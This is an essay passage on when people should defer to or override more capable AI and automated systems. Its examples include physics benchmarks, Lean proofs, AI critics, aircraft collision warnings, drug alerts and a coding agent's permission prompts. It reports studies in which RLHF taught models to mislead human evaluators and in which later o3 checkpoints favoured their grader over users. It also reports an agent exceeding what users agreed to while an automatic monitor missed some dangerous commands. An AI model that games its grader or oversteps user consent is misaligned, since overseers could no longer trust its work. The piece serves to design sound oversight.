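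*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a more systematic test, in physics. It gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems with numerical answers that were hard to guess. Each problem would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right. The researchers had first marked several of those 49 wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

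These were disagreements rather than clear mistakes. The graders saw two different numbers and assumed the machine's was wrong, as the pharmacist might when a recommended dose differs from her own. The result strongly supports Raz's refusal to let people override on that basis. It doesn't show that Astra had no hidden errors, because the rechecking started from answers that differed, so a mistake Astra shared with the expert would have been missed. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a September 2026 re-grading of leading physics benchmarks, reports that experts found broken evaluations in those benchmarks too.

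The weaker agents made more errors, and Chandra and colleagues say that some of these would have been obvious to an expert. For example, two agents took formulas for five-dimensional spacetime from a published paper and used them on a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5, which got 46 right, made subtler errors. This fits the worry that errors get harder to see as systems improve, but the evidence is a few errors by five agents.

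However, one of Opus's subtle errors was easy to check. It had used starting data from a related paper instead of the data specified in the question. Someone could have caught this by comparing the agent's inputs with the question, without doing the physics. The old date on the pharmacist's blood test is the same kind of evidence.

### When looking wrong stops being good evidence

An absurd-looking answer, like the pharmacist's other warning signs, is weaker evidence of a mistake when the system makes fewer mistakes. A more capable system can weaken that evidence further by finding right answers that nobody would have thought of, which may also look absurd. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers and gets 10 wrong, 5 of which look absurd to an expert. If 0.1% of its right answers also look absurd, she will see about 15 absurd-looking answers, a third of them wrong. If 0.5% do, she will see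 about 55, of which still only 5 will be wrong.

Some evidence shows that a system has made a mistake however good the system is. The missing 50 cents in Raz's sum proves that the total is wrong no matter who added the column. An illegal move would have been as clear a mistake from AlphaGo as from a beginner. AlphaGo's Move 37 was legal and only went against what good players were used to, which a much better player may have reason to do.

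So it matters whether an answer fails a condition that every right answer must meet or is merely unlike the answers a person knows. Raz's sum fails such a condition, while many of Grundmann's outrageous judgments are merely unfamiliar. The 17,500 mg dose falls between them. It doesn't break any rule of arithmetic, but doctors know a good deal about what too much vancomycin does to people, and a better way of calculating doses wouldn't change that. The pharmacist should still reject the dose, even from a system much more capable than she is.

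### Blunders that weaker players can see

Very capable systems still make clear mistakes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The opponents did not play Go well, but they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo because it made serious blunders. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, later beat the program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play, and said a person would have seen the danger quite easily.

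Hurd argued that we can't infer from a calculator's accuracy on easy sums that it is accurate on hard ones. The opposite inference can fail too. KataGo handled positions that defeat professionals but missed something an amateur could see. A hospital should therefore keep checking for absurd doses even if its system does very well with difficult cases.

The blunders were rare in ordinary play, though, and exposing them took opponents trained to look for them. Someone who had watched KataGo play thousands of normal games might never have seen one. Hurd's objection therefore still holds, because a long record without a clear mistake doesn't show that the system makes no clear mistakes, let alone that it makes no hidden ones.

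Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained against their attack. In 2024, Tom Tseng and other researchers tried three defences, including a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three. Developers can't assume that training a system on examples of a clear mistake will remove the cause.

### The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts

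On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Another fourteen needed revisions.

It is unclear whether a person or a program caught the error. If a mathematician noticed it on a quick reading, that would be good evidence that people can still spot some errors by a system that proves theorems they can't. If somebody found it only by working through the argument line by line, or if another AI system found it, the case looks more like Hurd's calculator. The second possibility is more likely, because a plus where there should be a minus looks wrong only to someone who has followed the steps before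 it. The error invalidated three results, which makes it a great mistake in Raz's terms but not necessarily a clear one.

Readers weren't in a good position to notice errors. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026), a paper on one group of the claimed results, calls most of the 722 manuscripts unreadable. The quick withdrawal is encouraging with regard to that one error, but it is weak evidence of how many others remain.

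### Training that rewards approval

Training can also make a system's errors harder to see. Many language models have learned partly from human feedback, which rewards answers that people are likely to rate highly. People can only penalise the errors they notice, so a model can get a higher reward either by making fewer mistakes or by making more convincing ones.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was right. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which wasn't intended to make the model deceptive, it persuaded them more often without being right more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming tasks.

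The researchers then rewarded the model only when its answer matched the known one or its program passed every test. Accuracy rose, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the model wasn't rewarded for explaining itself well, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Right answers could now look doubtful, while training for approval had made wrong answers look better. Both kinds of training made an answer's appearance a worse guide to whether it was right.

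This is one way a machine like Hurd's calculator could come about. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in a month and people notice 60 of them. After more training, it makes 70 a month and people notice 10. Anyone counting only the noticed errors would think the system had become six times better, although it still makes 70% as many errors as before and the number that go unnoticed has risen from 40 to 60.

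The models in the 2024 experiments were small and are now very dated, and the evaluators were rushed, so the exact figures don't carry over to current systems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) examines the incentive itself by testing whether a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. Suppose a model learns that its grader likes a certain style of code and starts writing in that style. It might be trying to please the grader, or it might have concluded that users like the style too. The researchers separated these explanations by training models on invented documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another.

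They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which had not included safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more often, which suggests that what the grader can check has a large effect on which errors survive. If the grader is a person with only five minutes, for example, the surviving errors will tend to be those that take longer to notice. The result doesn't show that the later versions' mistakes were harder to see, since a grader can reward correct answers as well as persuasive ones.

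### What a proof checker certifies

Hurd assumed that someone has to redo a calculation to find its hidden errors. In mathematics, a computer can do much of that work. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write out definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows. A proof broken by a sign error would fail this check. None of the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew had come with Lean code (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

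A successful check shows that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the code, but not that the statement means what the author intended. Xena, a blog about using Lean for mathematics, illustrates this with a slightly wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version stated for all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

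That mistake would show up when someone tried to prove the statement, because a false statement has no proof. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If someone stated the theorem only for n that are multiples of four, it would follow from a case Fermat proved. Lean would accept the proof, and a reader who didn't check the statement might think it covered the whole theorem.

Similarly, in about 38 of the 290 OpenAI manuscripts with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. The corollary is impressive in itself, but checking it doesn't directly verify the rest of the argument.

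Reading a statement usually takes far less work than reading a proof. For the ten results OpenAI released in August 2026, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* says that a reader has to check 12 formal statements instead of 249 pages. But some statements depend on many definitions. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in Lean currently takes more than 10,000 lines of code beyond the standard library.

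People also make mistakes with statements they have carefully read. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that researchers translated into Lean by hand and then reviewed. Later audits by AI systems exposed mistakes in 11 of the translations. For another 7, the audits revealed that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. A proof checked in Lean is therefore reassuring only if somebody has also checked the statement, and one human review may not be enough.

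The checker can also be faulty. Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept an invalid proof. This is a much smaller worry than a bad statement, because many people rely on the same kernel and can look for flaws in it, whereas each new theorem needs its own translation.

### Tests, totals and units

Most work has no formal proof, but people can often test it. A test shows that a program gave the expected result on the inputs someone tried. A program that returns the number of days in a month could pass a test for every month of 2027 and still be wrong about February 2028.

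A tester can cover the hard cases Hurd was worried about by constructing them from known answers. Suppose she writes down 38,417.25 and 61,582.75, which add up to 100,000, then makes fourteen more such pairs from different numbers and shuffles them all. She knows that the thirty numbers add up to 1,500,000, but the calculator has to do a long sum with large figures. If it gets several columns like this right, she has evidence about the kind of sum on which Hurd's calculator fails. This is evidence of the calculator's general reliability and doesn't confirm that its next total is right. It is also weaker the less her test columns resemble the ones she uses at work.

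A clerk can check the total itself for consistency without adding the column again. Suppose the thirty invoices, all in whole dollars, come to $15,236, but the total given is $18,236. The clerk can catch this with casting out nines, an old bookkeeping shortcut. It reduces a number to one digit by adding up its digits, then the digits of the result, until one digit is left, with nine counting as zero. The invoices taken together must reduce to the same digit as the correct total. The right total gives 8 (1 + 5 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 17, and 1 + 7 = 8), while the wrong one gives 2. The clerk still has to read every invoice, but never has to handle a number much larger than nine.

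The check misses any error that is a multiple of nine, so about one random error in nine will get through. It always misses two swapped digits, a very common mistake. If someone writes $12,536 instead of $15,236, the digits are the same, so the check gives the same result. If the clerk does the check correctly, failing it proves that there is an error, but passing it proves only that the total has one property of the right answer.

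Units work in the same way. If a formula for a length gives an answer in seconds, it is wrong, however clever its author. But a formula with the right units can still be off by a factor of two or have a misplaced minus sign. A useful check for the pharmacist would combine units and totals. If the system prints 20 mg per kilogram, a weight of 62 kg and a dose of 1,750 mg, she can multiply the first two and get 1,240 mg. She then knows something is wrong without having to decide what dose this patient needs. Even if the figures agree, the dose could still be based on yesterday's kidney function.

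An answer can pass a numerical check even when the argument for it is bad. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark for theoretical physics, warns that numerical agreement doesn't by itself establish that a derivation is valid. A flawed derivation matters a great deal to someone who plans to reuse it under different conditions, though it may not matter to someone who needs only the number.

### AI critics

An AI critic reads a piece of work and reports possible errors. This can help people supervise a system that is more capable than they are, because confirming an error is usually much easier than finding it. A mistake they would have missed can become almost clear once the critic points it out. For example, a mathematician might need weeks to read a long proof, but only an hour to decide whether a particular line has the wrong sign.

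AI critics were recently very poor at finding mistakes in scientific papers. According to *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, the best model in a 2025 test found 21.1% of the known errors in a set of papers, and only 6.1% of its reports were correct. By the end of that year, *To Err Is Human* described a GPT-5-based checker for published AI research. Human experts reviewed 316 of its reports and confirmed 263, or 83%. The second test was probably easier because it counted any objective mistake in a formula, calculation, figure or table, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

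An 83% confirmation rate means people waste little time on false reports, but it doesn't measure how many errors the critic missed. A critic that reported only one blatant error per paper could have a perfect confirmation rate. To find out what a critic misses, researchers can plant errors, as in the experiments on radiologists. *K2-Horizon* (2026) cautions that errors planted in mathematics can be ones that wouldn't arise in practice, and that models also confuse important errors with harmless typos.

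*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a number theory paper that several leading AI systems reviewed over 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, a critic that Liu helped develop, then found one while running on an older model. It uses one agent to propose errors and another to try to confirm them. A review that finds no errors can therefore be weak evidence that a paper is correct, and repeating it with similar systems may add little because they can keep missing the same error.

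In each of 11 OpenAI preprints, OSVerify also found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked. The theorems may still be true, since many mistakes in mathematics can be repaired. But this shows that a model able to produce a proof may miss mistakes in it that a separate critic can find.

Critics also object to correct work. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared AI proofs of Euclid's propositions with the proofs in Heath's classic edition. Two people with mathematical training reviewed the 29 errors it reported and confirmed 26. In the other three cases, the judge had objected that a proof left out cubes, which Heath's proof included but the statement the AI had to prove did not ask for. The judge had made the same mistake as the physicists who first marked Astra wrong, treating a departure from the human answer as an error. The reviewers could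 settle the matter by rereading the statement.

People who have received AI reviews seem to value them without wanting to rely on them. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* reports a survey of reviewers and conference chairs in which 46.6% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a human reviewer would have had trouble catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. If developers train a system to satisfy its critic, though, the experiment on o3 gives some reason to expect the critic to become less useful, because the system could learn which errors the critic misses.

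### Where no quick check exists

Even in mathematics, many answers can't be checked quickly. In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged that it was hard to establish whether they were correct without expert review. Lean can now settle some such cases, but only when somebody has produced a formal proof and a trustworthy statement of the theorem.

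A check can also succeed without addressing what people are arguing about. All ten of OpenAI's August results had Lean certificates. But Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported experts' complaints that some of the work used earlier ideas without citing them. OpenAI said it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and would make small updates. Lean cannot check whether an author has credited the right people or whether a theorem was worth proving.

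In medicine, the check often comes too late for the patient. The hospital can measure the vancomycin in his blood tomorrow and learn whether 1,750 mg was too much, which helps it judge the system but can't undo tonight's dose. Other decisions can never be checked this way. A court that detains a defendant will not find out what he would have done if released. A government that follows an AI system's advice on taxes can see what happened afterwards, but not what would have happened under a different tax.

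The hardest cases are those where people disagree about what counts as a right answer. In the vancomycin shortage, the pharmacist can check that the system used the correct names, weights and test results and counted the stock correctly. If all of that is correct, she still has to decide whether the eleventh patient had a stronger claim than the two who could take another drug. An AI critic might rank his claim higher, but she could not confirm that ranking by looking at one line.

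## Ways of building an override that leaves most recommendations unchecked

A pharmacist can quickly check many things about an ordinary dose, though nobody can quickly check who should get scarce vancomycin. A hospital that wants pharmacists to use those checks has to decide what happens when a dose fails one. Six choices determine whether the hospital still benefits from deferring to a better system.

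| Choice | Keeps most of the benefit | Loses it |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | The dose fails a check that takes seconds | The pharmacist would have given a different dose |
| How sure she must be | Sure enough that an override should do more good than harm | Any doubt will do |
| Who may override | Many people can pause a dose, but few can replace it | Anyone can put in their own figure |
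| What she must record | The failed check and the evidence for it | "Clinical judgement" |
| What happens during the dispute | The hospital has chosen a default and a time limit | The patient waits until somebody gives way |
| Who examines overrides later | Someone else, who compares them with what happened | Nobody |

The choice of trigger has the most effect on workload, because reviewing every disagreement would require someone to work out every dose. The other choices determine whether a review is useful. Airlines, hospitals and software companies have all had to make these choices, with very different results.

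### Collision warnings in aircraft

Most airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft. If one comes too close, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, which alerts the crew. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". If both planes have TCAS, their systems coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

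On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev taking 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were both flying at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the minute before they collided. TCAS gave both crews a traffic advisory 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, an air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend. Its crew was starting to do so when TCAS issued "climb" to them and "descend" to the Boeing.

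The Boeing's pilots followed their advisory. In the Tupolev, a copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev kept descending. The planes collided about 35 seconds after the two resolution advisories, and all 71 people on board died.

The crew had no clear rule for choosing between the controller and TCAS. International rules were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority. But the controller was badly placed to judge. He was covering two workstations alone, without visual conflict warnings. His direct phone lines had been down for over eleven minutes, so a colleague in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't reach him. He also didn't know what TCAS had advised.

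He made one mistake that the crew could see. He told them the other plane was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when they had been watching it approach from the left on their display. This was good evidence that he had misunderstood the situation, though it didn't prove that descending was wrong. The copilot said that the plane was on the left and questioned the descent twice, but he had no official function on that flight, and nobody acted on what he said.

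A resolution advisory also differs from a recommended dose because its value can depend on what someone else is doing. It is a good example of a directive that helps people coordinate, which Regan treated as a special case. A pilot might correctly judge that descending would be safer if the other plane flew straight on, and then descend into that plane because it was following its own advisory. So even a pilot with excellent judgement should usually defer to the advisory.

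### The rule after Überlingen

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever air traffic control tells them. *ACAS*, a guide for controllers on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, explains that international procedures now require this. The British version of the rule, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, makes an exception only if following the advisory "would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft".

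This exception covers things the crew may know and TCAS may not, such as that a damaged plane can't climb. It doesn't cover a pilot's own judgment of whether the other plane is a threat. The EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) found that some manuals could be read as letting crews disregard an advisory because they could see the other traffic. In *ACAS II* (2020), EASA asks manufacturers to correct this, because the plane in sight may not be the one that triggered the advisory, and appearances can mislead, particularly at night. Pilots don't judge traffic by sight reliably enough to dismiss an advisory as a clear mistake when the other plane looks far away.

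The exception lets a pilot decline to follow an advisory, but a separate clause forbids her to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. At Überlingen, if the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would probably have passed several hundred feet below it. Evidence that an instruction is wrong rarely shows that the opposite is right, so an override that only stops an action is safer than one that substitutes a new plan.

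The dispute is short because the rule sets in advance who is in charge. Once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, and until the pilot reports that the conflict is over, the controller may not try to change the plane's path and is not responsible for keeping it apart from other planes affected by the manoeuvre.

### How often pilots comply

A clear rule hasn't made pilots comply reliably. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace to examine 1,176 resolution advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. According to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal, pilots had responded correctly after eight seconds in only 38% of cases. They had not followed the advisory in nearly 24%, and in 33% the plane was moving the opposite way.

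Those figures understate how well pilots comply. The standard model allows a pilot five seconds to react, and a plane in level flight then needs 3.1 seconds to reach the required 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who did everything right could therefore fail the test by a tenth of a second, and a plane that was already descending when "climb" sounded would take longer. The researchers added a second method that allowed for this. Even by that method, about half of the pilots told to climb or descend didn't reach the required rate, and up to 22% went the wrong way.

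The study didn't investigate why. One possible reason is that ignoring an advisory seldom has consequences. In about two-thirds of European cases, the planes don't come significantly closer than air traffic control allows, according to SKYbrary's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*. A pilot who safely ignores several advisories may conclude that her own judgement is better. In the radar data, though, the planes passed farther apart vertically when pilots followed the advisory correctly.

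Coordination is also less common than the Überlingen case suggests. Michalski and Drozdowski found that both planes got an advisory in only 172 of 1,084 encounters. In the rest, the case for following the advisory depended on TCAS being more accurate and faster than the pilot, as the case for following most AI recommendations depends on the AI outperforming the person.

Airlines can at least find out how their pilots responded to advisories. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends that they regularly use recorded flight data to follow up advisories, as well as asking pilots to report them. The recordings matter because a pilot who doesn't realise she responded wrongly won't report the mistake.

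### Drug alerts in hospitals

With drug alerts, the computer checks the doctor's decision instead of the doctor checking the computer's. When a doctor orders a drug, the computer displays an alert if it detects an allergy, a high dose or a dangerous combination. Doctors override most of these alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a research review, cites earlier work in which they overrode between 49% and 96% of them.

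This isn't necessarily bad judgement, since the same review reports that many alerts had no clinical relevance and so weren't worth deferring to. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss alerts that could have prevented harm, a problem called alert fatigue.

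Override rates can also be misleading. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 drug interaction alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Doctors overrode 92.2% of them. But the most common recorded reasons were that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If those doctors did as they said, they kept the order but still acted on the warning. Recording such a reason is useful only if somebody later checks that the doctor followed through.

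*The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* analysed 46,212 alerts, also in Saudi Arabia, and found that physicians accepted between 71% and 78%, depending on the type of visit. Alerts about exceeding the maximum single dose were among the most common. These are easy to verify, which may have raised acceptance, but the figures don't show whether doctors accepted them more often than other alerts.

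### A trial of a near-hard stop

A soft stop warns the doctor but lets her place the order, while a hard stop blocks it. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, describes a "nearly hard stop" as one that a clinician can get past only by a deliberately inconvenient method.

Brian Strom and colleagues tested such an override in a randomised trial published in 2010. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial. The researchers built an alert against prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because the two together greatly increase the risk of bleeding. They assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to the alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them. The alert called the combination "completely prohibited" except when the patient urgently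 needed the antibiotic. To override it, the clinician had to call the pharmacy or enter one specific reason, preventing a type of pneumonia.

After 57% of alerts, doctors didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of equivalent cases in the group without the alert. But the hospital's ethics board stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed or prevented treatment that four patients needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient didn't get it as a preventive treatment. The other two got their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The researchers found no sign that the delays had injured anyone. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the alert to half of the clinicians.

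Four patients is a small number, but the alert had affected only 52. The trial's main measure couldn't have exposed the problem, because it counted a doctor giving up on a drug the patient needed as a success. The trial also didn't establish whether the alert prevented enough bleeding to justify the delays, so the ethics board may have stopped an alert that did more good than harm.

The design explains much of what went wrong. A phone call takes the same effort whether the doctor has an excellent reason or a bad one, so requiring one discourages both kinds of override and tests the doctor's patience rather than the evidence. While the doctor's judgment conflicted with the computer's recommendation, the default was to withhold treatment, with no time limit after which somebody had to decide. TCAS, by contrast, has a default that crews can act on within seconds.

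Even this alert lost some of its effect after three months. According to Penn Medicine, the hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the doctor, and about 300 patients a year still receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason. A call takes longer than a pop-up, but it lets the pharmacist and doctor discuss why this patient might be an exception.

When doctors override an alert nearly every time, a hospital should also check whether the alert is broken. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that reminded doctors to verify a patient's home medications but could appear before the pharmacists had done their part. Telling doctors to take the alert more seriously would not have fixed its timing.

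### Permission prompts for coding agents

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent for writing software and running commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked permission by default before potentially risky actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval.

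Users who approved 97% of commands would have been perfect reviewers if the 3% they rejected were the only unsafe ones. To test how well people catch unsafe commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Another AI model, which reviewed each command automatically, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

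Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than ordinary users because the code wasn't theirs. The article also doesn't report how often they rejected harmless commands. If they rejected 3% of them, as ordinary users did, their d′ would be about 0.8, not much better than that of the people who consulted a chatbot about easy puzzles.

By the published counts, the testers would also have added little to the automatic check. The check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people to notice too.

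Frequent requests for approval can also lead people to remove the safeguard. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything through. So a trigger that fires too often can leave a user less protected than one that fires rarely.

### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stopping it when they see a problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

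This preserves much more of the benefit of delegating, since nobody has to stop for each harmless step. But we can't tell from the figures whether people interrupted at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who interrupt for these reasons may be good at noticing that the agent has misunderstood them but not at noticing a dangerous command.

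Interrupting also works only when there is time to stop the action or undo it. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million.

A sensible compromise is to review the few actions that are hard to undo or affect other people. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who lets Claude Code work on his own code without approvals but checks each review it makes of other teams' work. The high rejection rate for plans may also show that people are well suited to judging them, since a user knows better than the agent what she wants built, though some of those rejections were probably matters of taste.

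Anthropic's automatic check now makes most of the decisions that users used to make. If it blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue, so a mistaken block often means one more attempt instead of a three-day wait. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that this was better than constant approval requests, but noted that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

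### Letting machines choose what people review

Another way to reduce the number of reviews is to have the AI ask for help when it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. This suggests that it can sometimes recognise when it needs help, though Anthropic warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

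A system's uncertainty can help people choose which recommendations to check, but it doesn't establish that their own answers would be better. Suppose the dosing system marks 500 doses as uncertain and gets 300 of them right. If the pharmacist would get 350 right, the hospital should let her decide. But these patients may be difficult for her too. If she would get only 275 right, letting her decide would lead to more wrong doses, even though the system correctly marked them as uncertain. A new blood test might help more than a second opinion based on the same chart.

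This trigger fails when a system is confidently wrong. AlphaGo's estimate of its chances stayed high for several moves after its mistake in the fourth game, so a rule based on that estimate would have alerted a person too late. The trigger also becomes less reliable if developers reward a system for finishing without interruptions, since the system could learn to request human review less often without making fewer mistakes.

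A second model can catch confident errors if it doesn't make the same ones. Suppose two models each choose between two doses for 10,000 patients, and each gets 200 wrong. The pharmacist looks only at the cases where they disagree and, to keep things simple, always finds the right answer.

| Share of the first model's errors that the second also makes | Disagreements to review | First model's errors caught | Errors nobody reviews |
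|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 392 | 196 | 4 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 40 | 20 | 180 |

If the two models' errors are independent, a pharmacist who reviews only their disagreements checks fewer than 4% of the doses and catches nearly every mistake. When the models disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so their disagreement is much better evidence of a mistake than a disagreement between a model and the pharmacist. But as the models share more errors, they agree more often, so the pharmacist reviews fewer doses and misses more mistakes. A hospital that tracked only the rate of agreement would wrongly conclude that its system was becoming safer.

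Two models can share errors because they trained on similar material or read the same wrong information. If both receive a blood test from before the operation, both may recommend 1,750 mg, even if they come from different companies.

Giving the second model different information may help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. In an early test, this check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the missed cases examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work may not be agreeing to let it overwrite the project's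 history.

A hospital can also require review whenever a patient falls outside the group on which it tested the system. This works even if the system is fully confident and a second model agrees, because the check relies on facts in the patient's record, such as a newborn's date of birth, and not on either model's output. But somebody has to define the rule in advance. A rule based on age and weight will miss an adult whose kidney function changes from day to day, although the system may have been trained on too few such patients. The hospital also has to revise the rule when the vendor updates the system.

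None of these triggers catches an error that both models make confidently about a patient whose case looks ordinary. To find such errors, the hospital needs to run the random audits described earlier and measure patient outcomes.

### A procedure for the dosing system

A hospital could start with a short list of tests for clear mistakes. None of the tests requires working out the right dose, and a computer can run them on every recommendation before a pharmacist sees it.

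| Test | What it compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling test | The dose and the hospital's maximum single dose | 17,500 mg |
| Total test | The separate doses and the daily total | Two doses of 1,000 mg, with a total of 2,010 mg |
| Weight test | The dose and the stated amount per kilogram | 20 mg/kg for a 62 kg patient, with a dose of 1,750 mg |
| Match test | The system's inputs and the chart | A weight of 137 kg for the same patient, because somebody entered pounds |
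| Date test | The blood test used and later events | A kidney result from before the operation |
| Repeat test | The new dose and the record of doses given | A second full dose an hour after the first |

A failed date test shows that the system relied on a result that may no longer apply, which is enough reason to run it again. The dose may still be right, since the patient's kidneys may not have changed. The hospital has to define the date test carefully. If any blood test more than a few hours old counted as a failure, the pharmacist would face constant warnings and soon start dismissing them.

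The list leaves out a dose that merely differs from the pharmacist's own estimate or is much higher than yesterday's. It also leaves out two reasons to stop a dose that apply even without a mistake: the patient is outside the tested group or refuses treatment.

The pharmacist should also be able to stop a dose because of a fact the system didn't have. For example, a nurse might tell her that the patient has passed almost no urine since midnight. The pharmacist should have to name the fact, and "the dose seems high" isn't enough. If the fact leaves her unsure, she can weigh the harm of wrongly stopping the dose against the harm of wrongly giving it.

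Anyone involved in the patient's care, including a junior nurse, should be able to pause a dose. At Überlingen, the person who questioned the descent had no official role. But someone who can pause a dose isn't necessarily qualified to choose another. The pharmacist should normally do as Lange suggested and run the system again with the corrected input, which takes minutes. If that isn't possible, she and the doctor can agree on a dose from the hospital's standard table.

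The hospital has to set a deadline for finding a replacement dose, because a patient with a serious infection can't wait three days. A dose that fails the ceiling test should never go ahead, even if the deadline passes. When the only problem is that the pharmacist would have chosen a different dose, the system's recommendation goes ahead on time. In every case, she records the test or fact, what she did and how long it took.

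Someone other than the pharmacist should examine these records each month, along with a sample of the doses nobody stopped. Checking only the overrides can show whether they were right, but not how many errors got through. The reviewers can also drop or adjust tests that mostly stop correct doses. The effect of a rejected recommendation is easier to estimate for vancomycin than for bail, because the level in the blood rises roughly in proportion to the dose. If a patient received 1,000 mg instead of 1,750 mg, the reviewers can estimate the blood level the rejected dose would have produced.

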